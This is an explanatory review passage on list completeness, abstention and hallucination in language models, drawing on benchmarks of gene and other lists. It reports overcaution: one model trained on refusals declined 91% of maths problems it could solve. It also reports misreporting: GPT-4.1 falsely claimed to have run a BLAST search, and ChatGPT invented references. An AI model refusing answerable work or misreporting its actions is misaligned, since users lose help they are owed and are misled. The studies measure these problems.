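Reinforcement learning lets a model try several answers and makes those with higher rewards more likely. If the reward only distinguishes correct answers from all others, "I don't know" gets the same reward as an invented answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

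The method compares each answer's reward with the average reward for several answers to the same question. If a model produces two wrong answers and two abstentions, the average is −0.5, so training makes abstentions more likely and errors less likely. If abstentions also scored −1, all four answers would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. If a model gives two correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.25, so the abstention is below average and training discourages it. Training therefore favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which amounts to the 50% confidence threshold set by a penalty of 1.

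The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B without a search tool, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Examples of "I don't know" | 20% | 34% | 47% |
| Rewards that treat abstentions as errors | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 31% | 21% | 49% |

The last two rows provide the kind of evidence that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lacked. With the same starting model, questions and method, one scoring rule eliminated abstention and the other more than tripled it. This shows that scoring can cause a model to guess, but the experiment used only small models and doesn't measure how much of the guessing in commercial models has this cause.

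The model trained on examples of "I don't know" abstained nearly as often as the one trained with the three rewards, but it answered far fewer questions correctly, so it must have abstained on more questions that it could have answered. The three rewards reduced correct answers more in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 23% to 19%, while its errors fell from 61% to 13%.

### The cost of needless refusals

A refusal is needless when the model could have answered the question correctly. Wei and colleagues found a severe case when they gave school mathematics problems to Llama models trained on factual questions. The original model solved 83% of the problems. After training on examples of "I don't know", it declined 91% and solved 2%. The model trained with the three rewards declined 3% and solved 85%.

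Refusals don't account for all of this damage, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions, without "I don't know" examples, also reduced the share of problems solved, to 16%. Even so, the result suggests that a model may not limit a learned refusal to questions where it lacks knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had described refusal as a skill that carries over to new tasks, and here it carried over to problems that the model could originally solve.

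The reward for abstaining also affects how many correct answers a model gives up. Wei and colleagues tested three values of this reward with Llama 3.1 8B, this time supplying search results. The confidence levels in the table follow from the rewards.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence above which answering pays | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
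| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again reduced errors by only 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points. The second increase could still be worthwhile for a clinical tool, where one error may do more harm than several missing answers.

### Declining part of a list

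When a model refuses to give a whole list, it often needlessly withholds items it could have supplied correctly. If a model can correctly name seven of a disorder's 12 genes, answering "I don't know" withholds all seven. Even a well-calibrated model can do this. Suppose it assigns each of the seven genes a 90% probability of being correct, and the probabilities are independent. The probability that all seven are correct is only about 48%, so a rule requiring 75% confidence in the whole reply would reject the list. Applying the same rule to each gene would keep all seven.

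Training that scores whole replies can encourage a model to refuse even when it knows part of a list. Suppose a correct reply scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong reply −1. A grader could treat seven correct genes with a caveat as correct, as an abstention or, because five genes are missing, as wrong. If it counts as an abstention, naming the seven genes scores no more than naming none. Scoring each gene separately would remove the problem, since the seven genes would score 7, a refusal 0 and a list that adds 13 invented genes −6. The "I don't know" token is more flexible because a model can produce it at any point in a text, but Cohen and colleagues mainly tested it on single facts.

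A useful partial answer also needs a statement that it may be incomplete. If a model can supply only seven genes from a list of 12, "I recall seven, but there may be others" is true whatever the total, and it gives readers a reason to consult a database. "Only seven genes are known" would be a new false claim and would suggest that there is no need to look.

The app has to accept a short list and include a field for the caveat. A separate field could give the reason for a short list, with different values for an empty search, missing knowledge and a policy refusal. The app should fill in the reasons it can observe, because the model might choose the wrong value.

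A caveat doesn't make the rest of the reply reliable. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that the judge had counted as abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of those, or about one in six of the 64, contained false information. If a reply lists seven genes with a caveat that five are missing, the seven still need checking.

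## Short lists and missing items

Many short lists come without a warning that they are incomplete. If a model names four genes for a disorder linked to 12, the eight omissions could have any of four causes. The model may not have learned the other genes. It may have learned some of them but end the list anyway. It may reach its output limit, the maximum number of tokens the software lets it generate. Or it may abbreviate, writing "and others" in place of names it could have given.

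The resulting lists can look much alike, but each cause leaves different evidence.

| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The model knows no more | Asked about the missing genes one at a time, it can't tell them from false ones |
| The model knows more but stops | It recognises some missing genes, or names them when it answers the same question again |
| Output limit | The software reports that the limit ended the reply, and a higher limit gives a longer list |
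| Abbreviation | The list ends with a phrase such as "and others", and a request for every name brings more correct ones |

Asking "Are there any more?" is a poor test of knowledge, because the question pushes the model to add entries. It is better to ask about each missing gene separately, and to ask the same question about similar genes that have no link to the disorder. If the model accepts six of the eight missing genes as linked and rejects nearly all of eight unlinked ones, that is good evidence of knowledge. If it also accepts six of the unlinked genes, it is just inclined to say yes.

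An output limit is usually the easiest cause to confirm, because the software that runs a model normally records why generation ended. A limit seldom affects a list of twelve gene symbols, which takes only a few dozen tokens, but it could cut off a list of 200 references. A model that reasons at length can also reach the limit before it starts the list, as happened in some of Dasu and colleagues' coding tests. Abbreviation is obvious to a reader but not to a program. Scores such as F1 count items missing for either reason as ordinary omissions, so they can't show how often output limits or abbreviation shorten the lists of current models.

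The length of a list is a weak guide to its completeness. Recall divided by precision gives the size ratio, which is the list's length divided by the full set's. This is 0.33 for the four-gene list. A list of 12 genes would have the ideal ratio of 1 even if only four of them were correct.

### How much of a list models recall

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran built ListQA to measure how well models recall whole lists. Its 44 annotators wrote 9,045 questions from 3,765 Wikipedia tables, mostly about sport, entertainment, politics and films. Each answer has three to ten items. Simple questions ask only for names, while complex ones also ask for details of each item, such as who received an award and whether they won. When the researchers checked 481 questions against their source tables, they found errors in eight.

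Scoring takes several steps:

1. A program splits the reply into its numbered items.
2. It measures how many words each item shares with each item in the reference answer.
3. It pairs the items one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest total overlap.
4. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, marks each pair as correct or incorrect by meaning. Any unpaired item in the reply counts as wrong.
5. The program calculates precision, recall and F1 from these marks.

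If any detail in a complex answer is wrong, the whole item counts as wrong. People also graded 571 of the replies, and their F1 scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the automatic ones.

The evaluation covered 34 models from eight families. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored highest, with an F1 of 36.5% overall, 44.5% on simple questions and 24.9% on complex ones. Claude Opus 4.7 came second at 35.0% overall, and just over half of the models scored below 20%. The table shows overall F1 for some of the models.

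| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With the source page, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not available | 60.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 37.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0% | 36.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0% | 18.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3% | not tested | 37.6% |

Reasoning raised scores by 2.7 to 9.2 points in all eight models that the researchers tested with and without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far higher than any of them, but it always reasons, so its score doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from reasoning.

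The low scores don't come from lists that are short but accurate. On a simpler measure that looks for matching text, Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning had a precision of 45.6% and a recall of 40.2%, so more than half of what it listed was wrong or worded differently from the reference.

Several features of ListQA limit what it can show about specialised lists. Most questions concern popular subjects, and 78% concern the United States. A model would probably recall less about a rare disorder. The prompt gives the range of three to ten items, so the results don't show where a model would stop without guidance. An answer of "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a list of ten invented films. The tests included no model from the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 generations, so the best current scores may be higher.

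### Replies with only one or two items

Some replies contained only one or two items, although the prompt asked for at least three. The table shows how often this happened alongside the change in F1 when the model reasoned first.

| Model | One or two items, without reasoning | One or two items, with reasoning | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.0% | 21.7% | +9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.1% | 12.4% | +3.3 |
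| Gemma 4 31B | 29.0% | 11.8% | +2.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 11.7% | 0.1% | +3.4 |

GPT-5.4 mini gave more of these very short lists when it reasoned, yet its F1 rose the most. It may have dropped doubtful items. Qwen almost stopped giving very short lists, but its F1 rose by only 3.4 points, so most of the items it added were probably wrong. If models had been leaving out many correct items, longer lists should have raised F1 more.

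Some of these counts may be wrong because the replies were split incorrectly. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's published pattern for splitting lists matches an item number only after a line break. Unless their software adds a break at the start, a three-item reply that begins directly with "1." would count as having two items. Reasoning could then change the count just by changing how the reply begins.

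The number of items in the correct answer made little difference to F1. Every model did better on answers with exactly three items than on longer ones, but usually by only one to three points. Longer lists are still less likely to be complete, because the model has to recall more items.

### Larger sets with a known boundary

*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested longer lists from more technical fields. The researchers wrote 1,183 questions whose answers are complete sets, such as the 88 officially recognised constellations. Their sources included textbooks, official documents and scientific reference works such as the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. The sets range from five to 161 items, with a median of 12. The researchers left out topics on which authorities disagree.

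Eleven open-weight models had F1 scores between 5.3% and 36.9% on the English listing questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, followed by Mistral Small 24B at 33.3%. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models did better, rising from 16.5% at 4 billion parameters to 27.3% at 27 billion. Across families, size predicted scores poorly, and the newer Qwen3.5 27B scored only 12.2%. The main results give F1 without separate figures for precision and recall, so they don't show how much each model's score suffered from missing items or from invented ones. The researchers tested closed models only on multiple-choice questions.

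Those multiple-choice questions required a model to work with a whole set, for example by grouping the constellations and comparing the sizes of the groups. How well a model had listed a set was almost unrelated to whether it answered questions about that set correctly (a correlation of 0.002). A model can sometimes pick the right option from partial knowledge, or make a mistake even when it has the full set. When Zhang and colleagues put the complete set in the prompt, average accuracy rose only from 31.9% to 33.9%. Adding an instruction to reason step by step raised it to 46.8%.

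### What a source page can fix

Supplying the answer helped much more when models only had to list it. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the Wikipedia page behind nearly every ListQA question and told them to use nothing else. F1 rose for all nine, with the smallest gain for Ministral 3 3B (34.3 points) and the largest for Gemma 4 31B (64.5 points). Gemma scored well below GPT-5.4 mini from memory but above it when both had the page. A model that scores poorly from memory can therefore still be good at compiling a list from a document.

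The experiment is close to a best case for search, because the researchers supplied the right page for 98% of the questions. A real search can return the wrong page or miss a database that isn't publicly available. Even with the right page, the best F1 was 84.7%, and the smallest models left out most of the items or got them wrong.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that recall from parameters is the main bottleneck. The gains support this, but they don't show whether a model had never learned the missing facts or had learned them and failed to produce them, because a page would help in both cases.

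A list becomes much harder to compile when its items are scattered across documents. *QO-BENCH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 785 questions about corporate events reported in 22,984 news articles. To list the firms that bought other companies in both 2012 and 2022, for example, a model has to find the buyers in each year and then keep those that appear in both.

In one condition, Qwen3.6-27B received the articles that supported the correct answer, so it didn't need to search, but it still found only 52.2% of the correct items overall. Recall was 77.6% on questions that required simple filtering but 3.9% on those that required finding the overlap between two groups. Two other answer models, one of them a frontier model, also stayed near 4% on the overlap questions. These scores measure only recall, so wrong extra items didn't lower them.

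Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen's failures by cause. Incomplete listing accounted for 26.7% of them, and what the researchers call abstention accounted for 22.1%. The rest came from wrong dates and mislabelled details, such as confusing a merger's announcement with its completion. On the overlap questions, the model returned an empty list 83 times out of 91.

A reader would naturally take an empty list to mean that no firm qualifies, which is false if two do, so returning one isn't necessarily an abstention. Like an all-purpose fallback string, an empty list also doesn't show what caused it. A note that the comparison failed would be much more useful.

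A different design did better on the overlap questions. A model first extracted the events into a database, then translated each question into SQL, a database query language, and ordinary software produced the list. Recall rose to 50.9%, even though this system had to work from the whole collection of articles. On simple filtering it scored 50.6%, lower than Qwen with the supporting articles, partly because it had failed to extract some events.

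### Recognising items without listing them

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* separates listing from knowledge more directly. Chen and colleagues gave models 15 ordinary English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "has at least eight letters". In one version, the model had to list every word that satisfied the rule. In another, it had to answer yes or no for each word. In a third, it had to write the rule as a short Python function, which a program then applied to the words. The researchers repeated this with 240 sets of words.

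The prompt contained both the words and the rule, so a model needed no specialised knowledge, and there was always an exact answer. The table shows F1 scores for the same sets of words, except that the tests with reasoning used 120 sets.

| Model | Judging each word | Listing the words | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.657 | 0.405 | 0.978 |
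| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.769 | 0.483 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.932 | 0.673 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.961 | 0.881 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.984 | 0.976 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 0.999 | 0.964 | not tested |

Without reasoning, every model was better at judging words than at listing them. Larger Qwen models did better at both tasks, but the gap between the two scores stayed at about 0.29. Qwen models also showed a gap with numbers. They judged numbers almost perfectly against rules such as "is even" but scored only 0.66 to 0.79 when listing them.

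Stopping too soon explains only part of this. In a further test, the model had to mark each of the 15 words as in or out, which removed the decision about when to stop. The 14-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 0.396 to 0.528, still far below the 0.761 it scored when judging each word separately. The smallest model had a more basic problem, since 42% of the entries in its ordinary lists were not among the 15 words.

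Chen and colleagues also tested whether training for brief, decisive answers was the cause. They gave the same prompt to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after instruction tuning, and the two versions had almost identical listing scores (0.384 and 0.382). The correct lists averaged 4.9 words, but the untuned version gave 8.5, a size ratio of about 1.7. In its usual chat format, the tuned model gave 5.5 words, close to the correct length, but its F1 was only 0.417. At those average lengths, that score corresponds to about two correct words, so the "silent omissions" in the paper's subtitle occurred here in lists of nearly normal length.

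### Synonyms recalled from memory

The tests with 15 words show that models can fail at listing even without a gap in knowledge, but a user who asks for genes doesn't supply the candidates. Chen and colleagues came closer to that situation by giving models a definition and an example and asking for every single English word with that meaning. The correct answers came from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning.

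Recall rose from 23% for the smallest Qwen model to 58% for the largest. When the researchers instead asked whether a particular word had the meaning, F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.79. These two sets of scores are harder to compare than those in the first test, because WordNet leaves out some synonyms. A model that lists one of them loses precision, but the yes-or-no questions rarely include such words. Recall is the safer measure here because listing a synonym missing from WordNet can't raise it.

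In a further test, apparently with the same synonym questions, Chen and colleagues combined ten random samples from each model. Recall rose from 34% to 55% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 42% to 49% for the largest, so single lists had omitted some correct words that the models could produce. The combined lists still missed about half of the correct words, and they included so many wrong ones that precision fell to 10% or less.

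The researchers then had each model judge its own combined list and delete the words it rejected. They had predicted that this would produce better lists than a single attempt, but they found no consistent improvement. The models were good at rejecting wrong words that the researchers had chosen but much worse at rejecting their own wrong suggestions. False genes that a researcher picks to test a model may likewise be too easy to reject, which would make the model seem to know more about genes than it does.

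### Why reasoning helps with some lists

With a rule such as "contains a double letter", a model can use its reasoning to check each of the 15 words and copy the ones that pass into the answer. This turns one hard listing task into 15 easy judgements. With the Python function, the model instead avoids the problem by writing down a rule it already has and having a program do the listing.

Both methods need a compact rule that identifies every member of the set and a way to go through all the candidates. A model listing genes from memory has neither. The spelling of a gene's symbol doesn't show which disorder the gene causes, and there are roughly 20,000 human genes to check. Reasoning about biological pathways or related disorders might help the model recall more genes, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all. The modest gains on ListQA fit this account, since reasoning can help a model search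 its memory but can't supply facts it never learned.

To test a case without a compact rule, Chen and colleagues had models write test suites, which are sets of checks that define which programs count as correct. A bad suite can reject programs that work. On 80 programming problems, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.65 to 0.86, still below the 0.96 it achieved when judging programs directly. Reasoning didn't improve GPT-5.1's F1.

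These results support the explanation but don't prove it. Writing a test suite is quite different from listing genes, because the model has to work out what a program should return from a written description. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the synonym test with reasoning, which would have been a closer comparison. The models here also ran at a low reasoning setting, and a model with more time to reason might do better.

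Where possible, a user is better off asking a model to write a rule or a query than to list the items itself. If a database records which genes are linked to a disorder, for example, the model can write a query for those genes and software can return every match. The result may still omit genes that the database lacks, but it no longer depends on how many names the model recalls.

### Why reviewers miss omissions

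A reviewer, like a user checking a gene list, can question the entries on the page but has to think of any missing ones without help, which the original model failed to do. Knowing how many items the list should have would show that some are missing, but not which ones.

Chen and colleagues measured the difference with lists of synonyms. They left some lists correct, added two wrong words to others and removed two correct words from the rest. Models then reviewed each list and proposed changes.

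| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Words added per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught additions six to seven times as often as omissions. The ratio fell to 2.3 for the largest model, but mainly because it proposed so many words. It added an average of more than five words to lists that needed none, though some of those words could have been real synonyms missing from WordNet.

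GPT-5.1's raw scores were more balanced. When it reviewed lists based on the 15-word tests, with all the candidates in view, it caught 94% of wrong words and restored 64% of missing ones, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct lists and added words to 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues put its real advantage at 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for omissions, and the second figure could be due to chance. The correction is rather severe, because it compares how often the model restored a particular missing word with how often it added any word. Still, it shows that a reviewer who keeps suggesting additions will restore some missing items without noticing that anything was missing.

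Reviewing a list can remove wrong items without adding the missing ones. Chen and colleagues describe signs of this in a system that wrote school test questions and their answer keys. An automatic evaluator failed 2,586 questions with open answers, attributing 316 of the failures to acceptable answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it. The system had already reviewed each key, and over successive rounds wrong answers became rarer while missing ones became more common. This evidence is weak because the evaluator confirmed only a quarter of its failing verdicts on such questions when it ran again.

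Training a model with an incomplete answer key can also make it less accurate. Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to name a number that satisfied a rule, using either a complete key or one written by a larger model. The model-written keys contained 93% of the correct numbers, and training with them lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the task was to name a synonym, the model-written keys contained 51% of the reference words, and accuracy fell by 18.5 points. Part of this larger drop may come from the scoring, which used the same incomplete WordNet lists used to train the comparison model.

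## Lists of genes and other biological data

Lists of biological data often require exact codes as well as names. The mouse gene *Atp1a1*, for example, has the identifier ENSMUSG00000033161 in Ensembl, a public genome database. This code is arbitrary, so a model that has learned a lot about the gene may still be unable to give it.

*From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) contrasts arbitrary codes with gene symbols, which usually abbreviate a meaningful name. It cites an accuracy of only 8% for GPT-4o at matching terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for signs of disease, to their identifiers. In the paper's experiments, a model trained on pairs of gene symbols and protein names could match some pairs it had never seen. Training on terms and codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology or the Gene Ontology gave no such benefit. A model therefore has to memorise each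 code separately, but it can sometimes work out a gene symbol. Presumably it can also produce a wrong symbol that looks right.

Models also have a great many items to memorise. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) collects records for over 190,000 human genes, far more than the roughly 20,000 that code for proteins. Many of the 190,000 have only a provisional name beginning with "LOC" and hardly appear in the literature. Variants are an even bigger problem. A single nucleotide polymorphism (SNP) is a position where one letter of DNA differs between people, and many SNPs are rare and have little written about them.

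### GeneTuring

*Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* (Shang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of knowledge with 1,600 questions in 16 groups of 100. Some questions ask for the official symbol that matches an Ensembl identifier, others for the chromosome that contains a SNP or the genes related to a disease. Each of ten setups, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and systems connected to genomic databases, answered every question three times, and the researchers graded all 48,000 answers by hand. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

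The graders recorded whether a model understood the question, whether it admitted that it couldn't answer and, if it did answer, how correct the answer was on a scale from 0 to 1. The invention rate is the share of understood questions that received a wholly wrong answer. Admissions have their own rate, so the results show whether a model that lacks the correct answers tends to admit this or guess.

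GPT-4o got 99% of conversions from Ensembl identifiers to gene symbols wrong without web access and 99% right with it. The team used one version through OpenAI's programming interface and the other through the ChatGPT website, so the two differed in other ways too, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large change. Web access also greatly reduced errors about gene aliases and about which chromosomes genes are on.

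GPT-4o gave the wrong chromosome for almost every SNP, and web access barely changed its results for this task or for matching SNPs to genes. Shang and colleagues suggest that many SNPs have little or no information online, but a better explanation is that the information was online and an ordinary web search didn't find it. They took the correct answers from a public website, and a system that directly queried the site's databases answered every question in both SNP tasks correctly.

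### When models admitted that they could not answer

Models often responded that they couldn't answer when asked to match a stretch of DNA to a chromosome or a species. One reply from Gemini Advanced, for example, was that nobody could determine the exact organism from such a short sequence alone. Models rarely responded this way when asked to convert an identifier to a gene symbol, although they were just as unable to do it.

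The study didn't test the reason, but it is probably the form of the questions. Biologists use software, usually a program called BLAST, to match a sequence of 100 to 150 letters, and the training text describes the task that way, so "I can't run that search" is a natural reply. Converting an identifier looks like an ordinary factual question with a one-word answer, and any gene symbol has the right form for that answer. The recognition signals that Ferrando and colleagues found might also contribute, since the first letters of an Ensembl identifier are familiar even when the number is not.

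A later model was less cautious with sequences. In *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model*, Danner, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the DNA and protein sequences of three well-known genes. It correctly identified the short insulin gene. For the other two, its replies included a claim to have run a BLAST search, but they identified BRCA1 as TP53 in one reply and HTT in another, and IHH as COL1A1 and MPZ. None of these proteins closely resembles the correct one. Three genes are too few to estimate an error rate. The claimed search makes the errors more harmful because it gives users a reason to believe the answers.

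### A penalty for wrong genes, but not for extra ones

For the overall score, Shang and colleagues scored wholly wrong answers −1 instead of 0, and gave 0 when a model admitted it did not know or failed to understand the question. If an answer can only be right or wrong, giving it therefore improves the model's expected score when the model is more than 50% confident, as in AA-Omniscience.

The penalty works less well for the questions that most resemble a request for a gene list. These questions name a disease and ask for its genes. The score is the share of the correct genes that the reply mentions, so extra genes don't lower it. For a disorder with 12 genes, a reply with seven correct genes scores 0.58, and so does a reply with the same seven and 13 invented ones. A list of 20 genes with only one correct scores 0.08 and avoids the penalty.

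For gene aliases, the team used the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This would score the seven genes alone at 0.58 and the padded list at 0.28. GeneTuring's scores for disease genes therefore measure how many correct genes a model can name, but not whether a user could rely on the list.

### Access to the right database

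The most effective remedy in these studies is to have the model query a genomic database. In *GeneGPT*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) showed a model examples of requests to the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) databases. When the model wrote its own request, software ran it and added the result to the text. The system averaged 0.83 on eight kinds of GeneTuring question, compared with 0.44 for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web, and 0.12 for ChatGPT. These scores aren't directly comparable with the newer ones, because the original GeneTuring had only 600 questions, as *GeneGenie* explains.

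Shang and colleagues built a similar system, SeqSnap, on GPT-4o. The model first sorts the question by type. Software then sends the query to BLAST or another NCBI service, and the model summarises the results. SeqSnap answered every SNP question correctly and placed 92% of human DNA sequences on the right chromosome, a task on which most systems without access to these services scored close to zero.

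This test favours SeqSnap, because the same team designed both it and the questions, and many of the reference answers came from the NCBI databases it queries. A tool also helps only with tasks its developers prepared it for. GeneGPT could match DNA sequences to the genome, but it scored 0% at translating DNA into a protein sequence, a task its examples did not cover.

Two other studies tested databases on clinical questions. In *Precision Grounding*, GPT-4o summarised 50 genetic variants, once with web search results and once with records from specialised databases. The database records raised an expert's average score for accuracy from 4.02 to 4.76 and for completeness from 4.10 to 4.94. They also eliminated clinically harmful errors, such as a summary of the wrong variant.

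*LA-MARRVEL* (2025) describes a system that ranks the genes that might explain a patient's rare disease. Models given only a prompt put the right gene first in only 12% to 15% of cases, and in the top ten in fewer than 55%. The full system, which combines a model with curated knowledge and a conventional ranking program, put the right gene first in about 78% of cases and in the top ten in 90% to 95%. Conventional tools without a language model reached about 50% to 75%, so the conventional software probably accounts for much of the full system's advantage over a prompt alone.

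### Cautious choices among given options

Huang and colleagues tested 27 models, some newer than those in GeneTuring, on 2,710 questions sampled from their benchmark. Some questions have several correct answers, such as all the proteins related to a gene, all its synonyms or all the tissues in which it is active. On these questions, precision was almost always higher than recall. The models mostly chose correct answers but missed other correct ones.

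The published scores below are out of 100 and don't separate precision from recall. For expression patterns, which describe where in the body a gene is active, half the score comes from the general category and half from the F1 for the list of tissues.

| Model | Related proteins | Synonyms | Expression pattern | Chromosome location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 83.9 | 55.0 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 82.5 | 53.6 | 44.9 |
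| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 84.8 | 75.0 | 45.7 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 84.6 | 35.5 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.4 | 45.2 | 34.6 | 14.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.8 | 49.7 | 38.3 | 18.0 |

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on expression patterns, but slightly worse on chromosomes and synonyms. Medical training also gave mixed results. MedGemma scored well below the general model of the same size on related proteins, but slightly above it on the other three topics.

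Huang and colleagues conclude that missing answers limit completeness more than wrong ones do. They support this with correlations across models, in which F1 correlated at 0.96 to 0.97 with recall but at only 0.69 to 0.86 with precision. The correlations show that good and bad models differ mainly in recall. They would look the same if every model had equally poor precision, so the better evidence is that recall was lower than precision.

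The format also favours precision because most of these questions are multiple choice, so a model can pick a wrong option but can't invent a gene that isn't among the options. On ListQA, where models had to produce the names themselves, more than half of the names Claude Opus 4.6 listed didn't match the reference. The caution that Huang and colleagues observed might also lead models to name fewer genes in their own lists, but a request for 20 genes would counteract it.

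Models were also much more accurate about well-studied genes than about those with provisional names. This may be because well-studied genes appear more often in the training text, or because their names contain clues, while a name like "LOC" followed by a number contains almost none. The comparison can't separate the two causes, but *From Memorization to Generalization* gives a reason to think both matter.

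Another group of questions has "no right answer" as the correct option because the database has no entry. Within each family, larger and newer models chose this option more often. Most models did better when the missing information was a synonym than when it was a chromosome. However, a gene has a location whether or not anyone has recorded it, so a model that picks a chromosome is guessing but could be right. GPT-4o was the best at choosing "no right answer" but only moderately good at giving complete answers, so a model that avoids guessing may still leave out a lot.

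### Genes for a voltage in the inner ear

*A Systematic Review of Genes Affecting Endocochlear Potential* (Kirwin, Lewis and Steel, 2026) contains a rare record of specialists checking a free gene list entry by entry. The team looked for genes that affect a voltage of about 100 millivolts in the fluid of the inner ear, without which the cells that detect sound don't work properly. They searched two literature databases, checked a curated list of deafness genes one by one and consulted Mouse Genome Informatics, a public database. They then used ChatGPT to look for anything they had missed.

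The team's first prompt told ChatGPT to search the literature for reports of a reduced voltage in mice and to give a reference and an Ensembl identifier for each gene. It returned 43 genes. Sixteen were already on the team's list, one was new and 26 were wrong, either because the reported voltage was wrong or because ChatGPT had made up the reference. A second prompt asked for any genes with a recorded voltage, in order to find those that do not reduce it. It returned 28 genes, of which six were already known, three were new and 19 were wrong.

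The final review contains 55 genes that reduce the voltage and 43 that don't. The recall figures here use those totals.

| List | Genes given | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, reduced voltage | 43 | 17 | 40% | 31% |
| ChatGPT, voltage not reduced | 28 | 9 | 32% | 21% |
| Mouse Genome Informatics, abnormal voltage | 29 | 24 | 83% | about 44% |

The first ChatGPT list was 78% as long as the correct one, so its length gave little sign that more than two thirds of the correct genes were missing. Its errors were also harder to deal with than the database's, because a reader can settle a doubtful case by reading the paper, but not if the paper doesn't exist. The five genes that the team rejected from Mouse Genome Informatics all came from real experiments that didn't meet the review's criteria. One used a higher voltage than normal, and another required two genes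 to be mutated together.

ChatGPT helped by supplying four new genes, although the review also credits one of them, *Ednrb*, to the earlier check of deafness genes. The other three came from the second prompt. Papers often don't mention a normal voltage in the abstract, so the database searches had missed many of these reports. For a team that was going to check every entry anyway, reading up on 45 wrong genes to gain three or four correct ones may have been worthwhile.

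Kirwin and colleagues identify the model only as the "August 2025 version" of ChatGPT. This doesn't establish which model answered or whether it searched the web, so readers can't tell whether poor results came from poor recall or a poor search. They noticed that the same prompt could produce different lists, especially with the paid version or the Deep Research feature, but they report figures for only one list per prompt. The review came out in March 2026, when the version tested was already several months old.

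### Entries that the reference does not contain

Kirwin and colleagues read the literature behind each gene. Checking against a single database would have been quicker but could have counted correct entries as invented. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* reviewed 130 signs of disease that two commercial models had linked to genetic disorders. All were of a broad type that Orphanet, a leading database of rare diseases, did not list for the disorder, so the researchers expected many to be false. They found published case reports for 42.3% and entries in another database for 27.0%, while the remaining 30.7% were invalid.

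The opposite mistake is to discard wrong entries before measuring precision. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer’s disease datasets* compares five chat products' lists of such datasets against a reference set of 24. DeepSeek found 20 of them, Perplexity eight, Gemini and Copilot five each, and ChatGPT two. The reported precision is 100% for all five, but only because the researchers first removed the invented and irrelevant datasets by hand. They acknowledge this and add that every product had produced some, with ChatGPT and Gemini the worst. Only the recall figures are informative, and they show how much a list's completeness can depend on the product.

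### Starting from a supplied list

Many biologists already have a list of genes, usually from an experiment, and want to know what the genes have in common. In *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2024) gave three GPT models 70 such lists, of three to 200 genes each, and asked for terms for the functions that the genes share. The usual method is a statistical test that finds terms appearing more often in the list than chance would predict.

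The team checked every term from GPT-3.5 that didn't match the official annotations and found no true fabrications. Their standard was lenient, because a term passed if it reasonably described even one gene in the list, whether or not it described what the genes have in common. In the stricter comparison with the statistical test, the best average precision for any model was 54% and the best recall was 37%.

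The results were also unstable. When the team changed only the symbols that marked the end of the prompt, the two lists of terms had an average Jaccard index of 0.22 at best. For two lists of ten terms, that means they shared fewer than four.

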